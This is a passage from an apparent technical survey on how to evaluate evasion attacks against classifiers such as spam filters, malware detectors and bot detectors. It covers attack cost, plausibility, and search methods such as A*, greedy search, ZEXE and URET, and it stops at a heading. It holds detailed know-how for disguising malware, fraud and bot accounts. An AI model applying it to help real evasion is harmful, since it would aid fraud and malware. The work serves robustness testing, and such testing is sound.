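Out of a million ordinary messages, the rule against hidden text wrongly flags 200, while the rule against "meeting" wrongly flags 120,000, too many for the rule to be usable. The rule against prizes catches most of the altered spam, but it catches the original spam equally often, so it improves the filter without detecting the attack.

*DroidBreaker* gives an example of an attack that transplants code between apps and had to add a single web address. The attack copied the whole component that contained the address, together with placeholder copies of standard Android components. A simple rule that flags such placeholders looks promising, but a tester would first have to count how many ordinary apps contain them. *DroidBreaker* rates these unwanted additions as high for three of the four earlier attacks that transplant code, medium for the fourth, and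 low for the six attacks that make finer changes. It objects mainly that the additions break apps, but they also give a defender more to look for.

An attacker who learns of a rule may find a way around it. After a first test, the tester should therefore rerun the attack with the rule in place, so that the attack can search for changes that avoid the trace. If the success rate recovers immediately, the rule offers little protection.

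### Whether an odd appearance matters

Researchers disagree about whether a valid attack has to look ordinary. *REPLICANT* states that an altered program should appear realistic when someone inspects it. *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper on a competition to evade malware detectors, also lists inconspicuousness as a constraint on real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation, which makes code hard to read, partly because it could make their apps more suspicious.

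However, hardly anyone reads a program's code before running it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that malware does not have to resemble the original program, so the total amount of change has only soft limits. Three of them also co-wrote the 2020 paper that made plausibility a criterion.

An attacker can ignore a changed object's distance from the original and still care whether it looks plausible, because plausibility depends only on the changed object. If the original message is "Free prize inside", then "A gift is waiting for you" shares no words with it but looks like an ordinary message, while "Fr3e prize inside" changes one character and looks like spam. A norm bound or a limit on the number of edits is therefore a poor substitute for a plausibility test.

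Size can still reveal tampering. AdvDroidZero modified thousands of components in each app, and a defender might notice an app that is much larger than others of its kind. Pierazzi and colleagues give similarity in size to harmless programs as an example of a constraint a tester may be unable to express with feature vectors.

Most copies of a binary file go unread, but analysts do inspect some. Suppose they examine 1% of the programs that a scanner has passed, and recognise an odd-looking malicious program 80% of the time. The probability that a single copy escapes notice is 1 − 0.01 × 0.8, or 99.2%. If the attacker distributes 100 variants with the same oddity, and the inspections are independent, the chance that all of them escape is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. If the programs looked more ordinary and analysts recognised only 10% of those they examined, the chance would be about 90%. A single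 discovery may give the analysts a rule that catches the remaining variants. Plausibility therefore matters little to an attacker with one target, but much more to one who wants to reuse a method.

### Measuring plausibility

The lecture slides *Trustworthy ML… for Systems Security* (Cavallaro, 2022) list user studies and automated heuristics as tests of plausibility, and precautions taken while changing the input as a way to ensure it by construction. Kuleshov and colleagues used one such automated heuristic, a language model's estimate of how typical a text is. Precautions are the hardest to rely on without a further test. For example, code copied from a real game is realistic in itself but may look strange inside a banking app.

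Plausibility also varies between attacks on the same kind of object. Kuleshov and colleagues found that people rated the writing of altered and original texts similarly, but participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues found altered texts clearly harder to understand. A tester therefore cannot assume that a result for one attack holds for another, even if both replace words.

Quiring used user studies for rewritten source code and for manipulated images, so testers can measure plausibility outside ordinary text too. Such a study needs unaltered objects for comparison. Suppose participants call 40% of the altered programs suspicious. If they also call 30% of the unaltered programs suspicious, and see equal numbers of each, they are right in

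(0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 55%

of cases, against 50% for guessing. With 15 participants who each judge ten programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 63%, and it is wider still if answers from the same person tend to agree. The study could not show whether people notice the changes. A small study in which participants do no better than chance is therefore weak evidence that an attack is inconspicuous.

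Participants should resemble the people who would see the object in practice. Experienced programmers should judge source code, and a security analyst may notice things in an app that its users would miss. Participants also become more watchful when they know that some objects are fake. This makes them harder to fool than people reading a busy inbox, but it may be realistic for a team that reviews suspicious files all day.

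For phishing pages, "Would you log in here?" is a more useful question than "Does this page look altered?", because a visitor might notice a clumsy layout and enter a password anyway. The tester can ask the same question about the original phishing page and the genuine page it imitates. If 30% of participants would log in to the original phishing page and 28% to the altered one, the changes have made the attack only slightly less effective, even if most people distrust both pages. Ben-Tov and colleagues counted phishing pages that worked and escaped detection, but this count doesn't measure whether visitors would trust them.

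### Deciding which checks to run

A tester can choose the checks by following the object from the attacker to the point where it does harm. Each step that alters the object calls for a test of the label after cleaning, each rule that can reject it calls for a test for traces of tampering, and each person who can stop it calls for a plausibility study. The tester can leave plausibility out if nothing on the route could stop an odd-looking object.

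Each check should use the version of the object that the classifier or reader receives. If a spam filter lower-cases a private copy of each message, the classifier should be tested on ρ(z′), the lower-cased copy, but the reader should judge z′, which keeps its capitals. If the server delivers the lower-cased message, both checks should use ρ(z′).

Spam usually needs all three checks, because software cleans and screens it before a person reads it. For malware that runs automatically after a scanner clears it, preprocessing and traces of tampering matter most. Inspection by analysts matters more the more often it happens and the more widely the attacker reuses the method. An app store that reviews every submission by hand needs a plausibility study with its own reviewers. For a tool that identifies who wrote a piece of source code, the tester should run a code formatter before the classifier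 if the real system does so, and ask programmers to judge whether the code is plausible if anyone will read it.

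## Pricing changes and searching for the cheapest valid attack

An attack that passes every check may still cost the attacker more than they gain from it. The adversarial cost of an attack measures the money, effort or number of changes needed to turn the original object into the evading one. The minimal adversarial cost of an input z, written c*(z), is the lowest cost of any successful valid attack on z, or infinity if no valid attack exists.

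The cost of any successful attack is an upper limit on c*(z), the lowest cost of a successful attack. Establishing a lower limit requires a search or a proof that rules out all successful attacks with costs below that limit.

### Why the number of changed features is a poor price

Ben-Tov and colleagues note that studies of tabular data measure cost in different ways. Some count the changed features, some use the distances common in image research, and at least one measures cost in money.

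The number of changed features is easy to compute, but it treats all features alike and ignores how much each one changes. Kulynych and colleagues found online services that charged about $2 to write a reply and about $0.025 for a like. Fifty likes would cost $1.25 and fifty replies $100, although each purchase changes only one feature.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures changes by their price instead of by distance. It gives the example of a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. An Android phone and an iPhone have no meaningful distance between them, but switching from one to the other has a price. A price can also depend on the direction of the change, whereas a distance is the same both ways. The paper's cost function c(x, x′) only has to be zero when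 nothing changes and positive otherwise.

For their search, Kireev and colleagues also assume that prices add up over the features:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

This assumption fails when changes come in bundles. Someone who buys an old account gets its age, its posts and its followers for a single price. A transformation graph can represent the purchase as a single edge.

### Setting the cost against the gain

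An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more than it costs, but a budget limits only the cost. Suppose a test allows $300 per attack. A $200 fraud that costs $250 to disguise would count as a success, although the attacker loses $50. The test would also exclude a $2,000 fraud that costs $500 to disguise, even though it leaves a profit of $1,500.

Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if

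g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest acceptable profit. If the changes do not affect the gain, this amounts to giving each input its own budget, g(x) − τ.

A defender rarely knows an attacker's exact prices, but estimates that do not exceed them are enough to rule out attacks. If the attacker can afford no attack at the estimated prices, they can afford none at the true prices. When the test also includes profit, the defender must not underestimate the attacker's gain, because an attack that looks unprofitable could then be profitable.

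Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on Twitter accounts, payment transactions and home-loan applications. Against a neural network that detects fraudulent payments, they could turn nearly every test transaction into a successful attack, with an average profit of $125. They then retrained the classifiers on altered examples. On the loan data, training with the same budget for every applicant did little to stop a profit-seeking attacker, and in one setting it increased the attacker's profit. Training with larger budgets for the more valuable loans worked better. Even when set to allow profits of up to $1 million, this training lowered the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

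They also tried the simplest defence, blanking out every feature the attacker can change. This lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data. They did not test a better defence on the Twitter data because it could have added so little accuracy.

### A toy account detector

The following detector shows how each criterion changes the minimal cost. It computes

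score = 2u + p − r − 3.6,

where u is the number of links in an account's posts, p the number of apps that it posts from, and r the number of replies it has written, at most 5. It flags the account as automated if the score is above 0. An automated account with u = 3, p = 2 and r = 1 scores 3.4. Changing any of the three numbers by 1 costs 1.

If the features could take any value, the operator would lower u, which has the largest weight. A change with a total cost of C lowers the score by at most 2C, so evasion costs at least 3.4/2 = 1.7. Realistic rules raise the cost:

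| Rules | Cheapest attack | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any values | Lower u by 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Whole numbers only | Two links fewer | −0.6 | 2 |
| At least two links must remain, and the only moves are one link fewer or one reply more | One link fewer, two replies more | −0.6 | 3 |
| The same, but the first added reply also adds an app | One link fewer, three replies more | −0.6 | 4 |
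| The same, and more than three replies look implausible | None | At least 0.4 | Infinite |

The two-link minimum could represent a payload, such as links to the products the account advertises. It stops the operator from removing a second link, so the operator has to make up the difference with replies, at one point each.

The extra app is a side-effect feature. Perhaps the operator has to connect a new app before the account can reply automatically. The first reply then lowers the score by 1 and the app raises it by 1, so the operator pays for a step that doesn't lower the score by itself. The cheapest attack now ends with four replies. If people find more than three replies implausible, the best remaining account has two links, three apps and three replies. It scores 0.4, and the detector still flags it.

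The plausibility criterion alone would not have stopped the operator, because without the extra app, the attack that costs 3 ends with exactly three replies and passes. Testing each criterion separately could therefore fail to show that no attack satisfies them all.

The toy detector also shows that choosing the attack with the fewest changed features can miss the cheapest one. Under the rules in the third row, the operator could leave the links alone and add four replies, for a score of −0.6. That attack changes only one feature but costs 4, while the cheapest attack changes two features and costs 3.

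### Searching in order of cost

Uniform-cost search finds the cheapest attack on a transformation graph. It keeps a list of the accounts it has reached, each with the cost of the cheapest known route to it, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the account with the lowest cost off the list.
2. If this account evades the detector, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, expand the account: add every account one step away to the list, with its total cost, unless a route that is at least as cheap is already known.

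Every step has a positive price, so an account that comes off the list later cannot be cheaper than an earlier one. The first evading account to come off the list is therefore a cheapest one. The method works for any classifier and needs only its labels.

Its weakness is that it expands every node with a lower cost than the attack it finds. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with two features that can each move up to 30 steps in either direction. They put the number of nodes at 4³⁰, which would take 36 years to search at a billion per second. But 4³⁰ is the number of routes, and many routes lead to the same account. There are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts, so a search that records which accounts it has visited would finish almost at once. With ten such features, however, there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts, which would take roughly 23 years to search at the same speed.

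### A* and admissible heuristics

The A* algorithm reduces the work by estimating the remaining cost of getting each account v past the detector. It adds this estimate, the heuristic h(v), to the cost so far, g(v), and takes the account with the lowest total off the list.

A* returns a cheapest attack if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A* were about to return an attack that costs more than the minimum c*. Some account v on a cheapest route would still be on the list. Its total, g(v) + h(v), would be at most c*, because h(v) does not exceed the cost of the rest of that route. A* would therefore have taken v off the list first.

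For the toy detector, half the score is an admissible heuristic for flagged accounts, with h = 0 for the rest. Each step costs 1 and lowers the score by at most 2, so f/2 never overestimates the cost of bringing a score of f down to 0. This holds under all the whole-number rules in the table, because forbidding moves or adding an unwanted app never lowers the cost of evasion. If removing a link also removed an app at no added cost, one step could lower the score by 3, and the heuristic would have to be a third of the score.

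When the operator may change any feature by whole steps, A* begins with these totals:

| Account | Cost so far | Half the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One link fewer | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| One app fewer, or one reply more | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Two links fewer | 2 | 0, evades | 2 |

A* expands the original and the account with one fewer link, then finds the attack. Uniform-cost search would expand the original and all six accounts one step away before considering any account two steps away.

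Under the rules in the third row of the earlier table, the same heuristic does not reduce the number of accounts A* expands. Five accounts cost less than 3 to reach, and A* expands all of them because their totals are also below 3. Half the score underestimates the remaining cost once the operator has reached the two-link minimum, because each further step then lowers the score by only 1. With a heuristic that reflects this and rounds up to whole steps, A* expands only the three accounts on the cheapest route, provided it breaks ties between totals in favor of the lower score.

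For a linear classifier with weights w, Kulynych and colleagues use the general formula

h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*,

where f(x) is the score relative to the threshold and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. If cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which gives 3.4/2 for the toy account. Their proof requires the price of each step to equal the distance between the two feature vectors. A route made of such steps is at least as long as the straight line to its end, and no evading vector is closer than h(x). The toy reply that also adds an app changes two counts for a price of 1, so their proof does not cover it, though the argument about points per step does.

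Computing an admissible heuristic for a nonlinear classifier takes more work. A faster method replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around each input, but this can overestimate the remaining cost. When Kulynych and colleagues tried it on one nonlinear classifier, every attack it found still had the lowest possible cost, although this was not guaranteed.

If even A* is too slow, the tester can give up some precision:

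| Search | What it examines next | Cost of the attack it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | The lowest cost so far | Minimal |
| A* | The lowest cost so far plus h | Minimal, if h is admissible |
| Weighted A* | The lowest cost so far plus ε·h, with ε > 1 | At most ε times the minimum, if h is admissible |
| Hill climbing | Only the best-scoring account | No guarantee |

If a weighted search with ε = 5 returns an attack costing 10, no attack costs less than 2. An unfinished A* search also gives a lower bound on the minimal cost, which is the lowest total on its list. In the third-row example, the lowest total is 2.2 after A* has expanded the original and the account with one fewer link. Costs in that example are whole numbers, so evasion costs at least 3.

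### The cost of disguising a bot

Kulynych and colleagues ran these searches on the 41 test accounts that their bot detector had flagged. Each step moved one numerical feature to a neighbouring bucket or switched the use of one app on or off, and all steps counted equally. The smallest successful attack took 2.2 changes on average, or 3.9 when the attacker wanted the detector to have 75% confidence in the wrong label.

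A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but it sometimes took longer because computing the heuristic takes time. Its advantage also depended on the norm used to measure distance. Heuristics based on two other norms were so small compared with the cost of a step that A* had to go through nearly all accounts of equal cost, much like uniform-cost search.

The largest gap between a minimal cost and its continuous estimate is 26-fold, and it probably comes from an account just above the threshold. A hypothetical account with a score of 0.4 has a continuous bound of 0.2, but its operator must take one whole step, which costs five times as much.

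On this detector, faster searches still found attacks at or near the minimum cost. Weighted A* with ε = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. For the basic attack, all the weighted searches and hill climbing found attacks of minimal cost. For the high-confidence attack, a few of the attacks they found had costs up to 1.2 times the minimum. A search with a random heuristic found attacks with costs up to 11 times the minimum.

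The researchers then replaced the equal prices with the dollar prices of the online services. They allowed only increases in tweets, replies, likes and retweets:

| Attack | Accounts with a valid attack | Average minimal cost | Highest minimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evasion | 70% | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| At least 75% confidence | 19% | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The highest cost is lower for the harder attack because the costs cover only accounts for which an attack exists, and the accounts that had been expensive to disguise may no longer have one. A tester should therefore report the average along with the share of inputs that have no attack, or treat the cost of those inputs as infinite and report the median, which would be infinite for the harder attack.

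Kulynych and colleagues also used the method to protect people from censors, who may use a classifier to guess from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a forbidden website. Removing packets would damage the page, so the only permitted change was to add a dummy packet. The features did not allow an admissible heuristic, so the search used hill climbing on the classifier's score instead. It disguised all 577 recorded visits with an average of 12 extra packets. Existing defences added up to 3,000 packets, and most succeeded in only 70–80% of cases. Hill climbing may have missed attacks that add fewer packets, so 12 is an upper limit on the average minimum number needed.

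### When greedy choice is good enough

Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that, at each step, makes the change with the largest gain in score per dollar. They compared the costs of its attacks with the minimum costs, which they found by uniform-cost search. The median ratio of greedy cost to minimum cost was 1, so at least half of the greedy attacks were as cheap as possible. The average ratio was 1.8, and a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. Reporting greedy costs as minimum costs could therefore greatly overstate the robustness of some inputs.

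The extra app in the toy example shows one way greedy search can fail. After the search removes a link, adding a reply leaves the score at 1.4. A greedy search that requires an improvement at every step stops there, although two more replies would have completed the attack.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, describe a condition under which greedy choice works reasonably well. Let F(S) be the highest target score that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The attacker may change at most m words and wants the set with the highest F(S), a problem that is NP-hard in general. F is submodular if changes have diminishing returns. Formally, whenever A is a subset of B and the word w is outside B,

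F(A ∪ {w}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {w}) − F(B).

For example, a filter that subtracts 2 points if a message contains "meeting", "lunch" or both gives diminishing returns, because adding the second word doesn't lower the score further. The filter from the hill-climbing example gives increasing returns, because it subtracts 3 points only if both words occur.

If F is submodular, a greedy choice of m words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. This guarantee applies to the score reached with a fixed number of changes, not to the number of changes needed for evasion. Suppose the target score starts at 0.1, evasion requires 0.5, and the best m changes would raise it to 0.7. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 0.48, so it may fail even though a valid attack exists.

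Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simple kinds of network:

- A convolutional network, which scores short windows of text and keeps the highest result from each filter. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and every permitted replacement must raise the filters' responses or leave them unchanged.
- A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary must be a single number, two of the weights must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect.

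The networks in the experiments did not meet these conditions. For instance, the recurrent network's summary had 512 numbers. The results therefore show how the search performs in practice but do not test the theorem.

Their attack limits replacements by similarity and likelihood, much as Kuleshov and colleagues do, but drops the likelihood rule for emails. The search uses gradients to pick five promising words at a time, then tries all combinations of their replacements. When the attack could change up to 20% of an email's words, it fooled a convolutional spam filter in 45.3% of cases. A greedy search that changed one word at a time succeeded in 24.9%, and a search that relied on gradients alone succeeded in 3.4%.

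Gradients alone do badly partly because changing a whole word is too large a step for a gradient to estimate its effect accurately. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks against graph classifiers, adds that gradients ignore interactions between changes, so two changes that each raise the loss may lower it when made together.

### Weaker conditions for greedy search

Few useful classifiers have strictly diminishing returns. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020) therefore measures how far a classifier departs from this condition. Its submodularity ratio, γ, compares the sum of the gains from individual changes with the gain from making them together, and takes the worst case over all sets up to a given size. The greedy search then achieves at least

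1 − e^(−γ)

of the largest possible gain. The guarantee is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. For the filter that reacts only to both words, the individual gains are zero, so γ = 0 and the guarantee disappears.

The paper shows that γ has a positive lower bound if the classifier's score does not curve too sharply between the inputs that the attacker can reach. It concludes that smoother classifiers are easier to attack, but the theorem implies only that greedy search comes closer to the best attack on them. A less smooth classifier may still have a cheap attack that greedy search misses.

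The experiments used recurrent networks that predict the next step of a computer intrusion or a patient's risk of heart disease. Forcing the weights to be positive made the intrusion classifier easier to attack and lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7%. A full greedy search fooled nearly all the networks with one change on average. When one change is enough, trying each change on its own will find it, whatever the value of γ, so the experiments barely test how the search handles interactions between changes. The paper also leaves functionality to future work, so a tester would have to remove invalid changes from the list before applying the method.

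### Rounding to present or absent

Many malware detectors use binary features, which record whether a program contains a particular component. A gradient attack on such a detector typically gives some features fractional values. Suppose it raises three absent features from 0 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10. Rounding at 0.5 returns all three to 0 and undoes the attack. Random rounding switches each feature on with a probability equal to its value, so it may switch on the third and leave the first two off.

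*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) proposes a rounding method that ranks features by their fractions. It switches on the feature at 0.45 and checks the detector, then switches on the one at 0.40 if the program is still detected, and stops as soon as the program evades. When applied to a standard gradient attack on an ordinary neural network, this method kept the success rate at 100%, compared with 49.45% for the next best rounding method.

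They also built an attack around this rounding. It seeks a vector with few changed features and tries to evade a second detector that looks for tampering. Its main target was PAD-SMA, a defence that had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 earlier gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Much of that apparent robustness had come from weak searches. The new attack succeeded in 94.56% of cases without a limit, 89.79% with a budget of 50 features, and 36.34% with fewer than 10.

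The method does not guarantee minimal cost. Its rounding never reverses a switch, even if a later one makes it unnecessary. The method also assigns every feature the same cost and works only on vectors. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi assume that an approximate inverse of the feature mapping can turn the result into a working program, so the success rates do not establish that the resulting programs work.

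### Searching over changes that preserve function

Another approach limits the search to changes that preserve functionality. Rando, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection*, present ZEXE, an attack that injects content into a Windows program without affecting what the program does. The search changes only the injected content and leaves the original code fixed. The tester sets the size of the injected content in advance, which also limits the part of the attack's cost that depends on size.

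ZEXE represents the content as a vector of numbers and uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates slopes from the classifier's scores instead of computing gradients. For a starting point v, a direction p and a step length h, the estimated slope is

(F(v + hp) − F(v)) / h,

where F is the loss that the attacker wants to lower. The search combines estimates from several random directions and moves downhill. If the estimated slope is nearly flat, it starts again from a random point.

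The accompanying theorem assumes that F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in v can cause only a proportionally small change in the loss. Under this assumption, it limits the average slope of a smoothed version of F between restarts. The search therefore approaches a flat place on the smoothed surface, but the theorem does not guarantee that the program found there evades the detector or that the attack has minimal cost.

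The experiments do not satisfy its assumption either. Before ZEXE builds a program, it reduces each number to its integer part. If the toy detector counted only whole replies, its score would drop by a full point when r reached 2, even if r had risen only from 1.99. One of the two attacked detectors was a collection of decision trees, whose scores also jump. Even without these problems, the theorem's query count grows with d²√d, where d is the number of values to optimise. With about 100,000 values, that factor is about three trillion, while each attack was limited to 1,000 queries.

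ZEXE's practical results have to stand on their own. The researchers tested it on 200 malicious programs and compared it with GAMMA, which injects content taken from harmless programs:

| Detector | Attack | Evasion rate | Average injected content | Average queries for an evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | ZEXE | 60% | 212 KB | 92 |
| Neural network | GAMMA, best setting | 58% | 882 KB | 14 |
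| Decision trees | ZEXE | 37% | 476 KB | 187 |
| Decision trees | GAMMA, best setting | 20% | 1,514 KB | 10 |

ZEXE is better if keeping the addition small matters most, for example because large additions look suspicious. If each query risks exposing the attacker, GAMMA may be better against the neural network, where the two attacks have almost equal evasion rates. Adding random content of the same size as ZEXE's evaded the two detectors in 27% and 20% of cases, so part of ZEXE's success came from simply adding content.

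### A general search and its definitions

URET, the toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues, separates the search from the rules of the domain. The user specifies which transformations are permitted, what limits apply to individual values, and how values depend on each other, such as a total that must equal the sum of two other values. URET applies these rules after each change. The user also chooses how to score objects, rank possible next changes, and search. One search option is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best objects at each stage.

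These choices affect both the speed and the success of a test. One experiment attacked a classifier that recognises web addresses generated by malware, with up to three edits to each address:

| Search | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search that tries every next edit | 85% | 0.36 s |
| Beam search with a trained model to rank edits | 70% | 0.40 s |
| Random search that becomes more selective over time | 62% | 1.00 s |
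| Beam search with a table of average effects | 45% | 0.28 s |
| Beam search with random edits | 23% | 0.09 s |

Aiming at a feature vector from a gradient attack was slower and succeeded less often than using the classifier's loss directly. With the feature vector as the target, the search that tried every edit succeeded in 56% of cases and took 22.8 seconds. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that some of the target vectors matched no real address.

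URET does not guarantee minimal cost, and the validity of its results depends on the user's definitions. In a test of mortgage classifiers, it fooled a logistic regression on every application with about one change on average. But the seven features it could alter included the applicant's age, gender and race. Changing them may be useful in a test for discrimination, or if applicants can lie on the form. If the test is meant to show what an honest applicant could do to get a loan, it counts impossible changes as successes, and a better search would not correct this because it would only find more such changes.

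## How hard the search can be, and when it must fail

A search can fail because there is no valid attack to find, as in the strictest version of the toy account detector. It can also fail because a valid attack exists but takes too long to compute, even for someone who can inspect the whole classifier. Or an attacker who can learn about the classifier only by submitting objects may need more queries than any real system would answer. A tester who finds nothing has to work out which limit was responsible, since more computing time or a cleverer search may overcome the last two but not the first.

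### Evasion as a logic puzzle

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, are common classifiers for tabular data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether an account has more than three replies, and outputs a number. The ensemble adds up these numbers and compares the total with a threshold.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that finding an input on the other side of a tree ensemble's threshold is NP-complete. An attacker can quickly check a proposed input by running the classifier on it, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly find such an input for every ensemble.

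The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three alternatives each. Solving it means finding values for the variables that make at least one alternative in every clause true. A tiny formula might have these clauses:

- A, or B, or C
- not A, or not B, or C
- A, or not B, or not C

Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause into a tree that asks about its three variables. Only one combination of answers makes the clause false. For that combination the tree returns minus the number of clauses, here −3, and for every other combination it returns 1. Suppose the ensemble flags an input unless the total is above 0:

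| Values of (A, B, C) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Any of the other five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An input evades exactly when it satisfies every clause. With m clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores m, while one that fails any clause scores at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. A fast way to evade every ensemble would therefore also be a fast way to solve every 3-SAT formula. The toy formula has only eight combinations to try, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

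The proof does not depend on the cost of the changes, so in the worst case evasion is just as hard for an attacker with no cost limit.

Rules about which objects are valid can make the search just as hard, even when the classifier is very simple. Suppose a record has many yes-or-no fields and a switch, and the classifier checks only the switch, flagging the record when it is on and passing it when it is off. Any combination of fields is valid while the switch is on, but when it is off, the fields must satisfy a list of rules like the clauses above. Finding a valid attack therefore means solving the formula.

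### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness means that some ensembles are hard to evade, but the ensembles that people actually train may be easy. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore also built an exact method for finding the cheapest evasion. It translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers:

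1. A variable for each question records the answer. Inequalities keep the answers consistent, so that a count below 3 is also below 5.
2. A variable for each possible end point of a tree records whether the input arrives there. Equations make sure that it reaches exactly one end point per tree, and that this matches the answers.
3. An inequality requires the total to be on the other side of the threshold.
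4. The program minimises the cost of the changes.

The tester can add linear validity rules. For example, one equation can require that an account belong to exactly one age bucket.

The researchers tested the method on classifiers that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes, starting from 100 images that all the models labelled correctly. A general-purpose solver found the smallest changes that caused errors in a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees. Both were easier to evade than the five other models under all four measures of distance.

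A boosted ensemble that the researchers had hardened by training it on more than 11 million altered images was much harder for the solver to handle, and the search was still expanding after a day. A fast greedy search could supply evading images as starting points, so the unfinished exact search did not mean that the images were safe. Evading the hardened ensemble took more changed pixels than evading the original, but it was easier by the other three measures, which take account of how much each pixel changes. The time a solver needs is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker must change an image.

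### Finding a cheap attack by queries

An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier may still be able to submit objects and see which ones it flags. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many queries it takes to find an attack of nearly minimal cost. The attacker starts with one object that the classifier flags and one that passes, and must find a passing object that costs at most k times the minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

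For linear classifiers with continuous features, k can be as close to 1 as the attacker likes if the cost is a weighted sum of the changes. The lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in the cost.

A Boolean feature is either present or absent, so the attacker can change it only once and usually needs a combination of changes. If every change costs the same, Lowd and Meek guarantee a factor of 2. A simple local search is enough to achieve this. The attacker starts with the passing object, lists the features in which it differs from the original, and tries two kinds of move, keeping any result that still passes:

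- undo one change, or
- undo two changes and make a new one instead.

Each successful move shortens the list by one. With 100 features, the search needs at most about 4 million queries, compared with about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

The search can stop before it finds the smallest number of changes that works. Suppose the score has to fall by 6 points, the list has three changes worth 2 points each, and two unused changes are worth 3 points each. Undoing one listed change leaves a fall of 4 points, and swapping two for an unused one leaves 5, so the search stops at three changes although two would be enough. But when it stops, every unused change is worth less than any two listed changes combined, so a list less than half as long could not lower the score enough.

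*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the continuous result to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passing ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set.

Suppose the set of flagged inputs is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature. To test a cost C, the attacker changes one feature at a time, in each direction, by the amount that costs C. This takes 2D queries for D features. If the classifier flags all 2D inputs, it also flags every input that costs C or less, because each of those is a weighted average of the 2D inputs. If the classifier doesn't flag one of them, that input is an attack at cost C. A binary search over C then narrows the gap between the highest cost ruled out and the lowest cost at which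 an attack has been found.

For the toy account detector with continuous features, the classifier flags all six corners at a cost of 1, but lowering the number of links by 2 evades it. The attacker next tries a cost of 1.41, the geometric mean of 1 and 2, and then 1.68, but the classifier still flags every corner. At 1.83, the corner with fewer links passes. These three rounds take at most 18 queries and give the attacker an attack within 10% of the minimum cost of 1.7.

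The results depend heavily on the cost measure:

| Classifier | Cost measure | Guaranteed factor | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Boolean features | Number of changes | 2 | Polynomial |
| Linear, continuous features | Weighted sum of changes | 1 + ε | Polynomial |
| Flagged inputs convex | Weighted sum of changes | 1 + ε | At most 2D per search step |
| Passing inputs convex | Weighted sum of changes | 1 + ε, with high probability | About D⁵, apart from logarithmic factors |
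| Flagged inputs convex | Straight-line distance | 1 + ε | Exponential in D |

For the last row, Nelson and colleagues prove that every method needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of 2 can take 1.3 million.

Suppose the flagged inputs fill a ball around the original, except for a thin cap removed by a flat cut. The successful attack closest to the original is at the centre of the cut. An attacker who can only query the classifier has to query in roughly the right direction to notice the cut, and in 100 dimensions a thin cap covers a tiny share of all directions. An attacker who could read the classifier's formula would compute the distance to the cut in one step.

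This attack is easy to compute but hard to find by queries. With a tree ensemble, the computation can be the hard part. An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need to query the real system, but may still have to solve a 3-SAT formula to find an attack.

### When queries must be real objects

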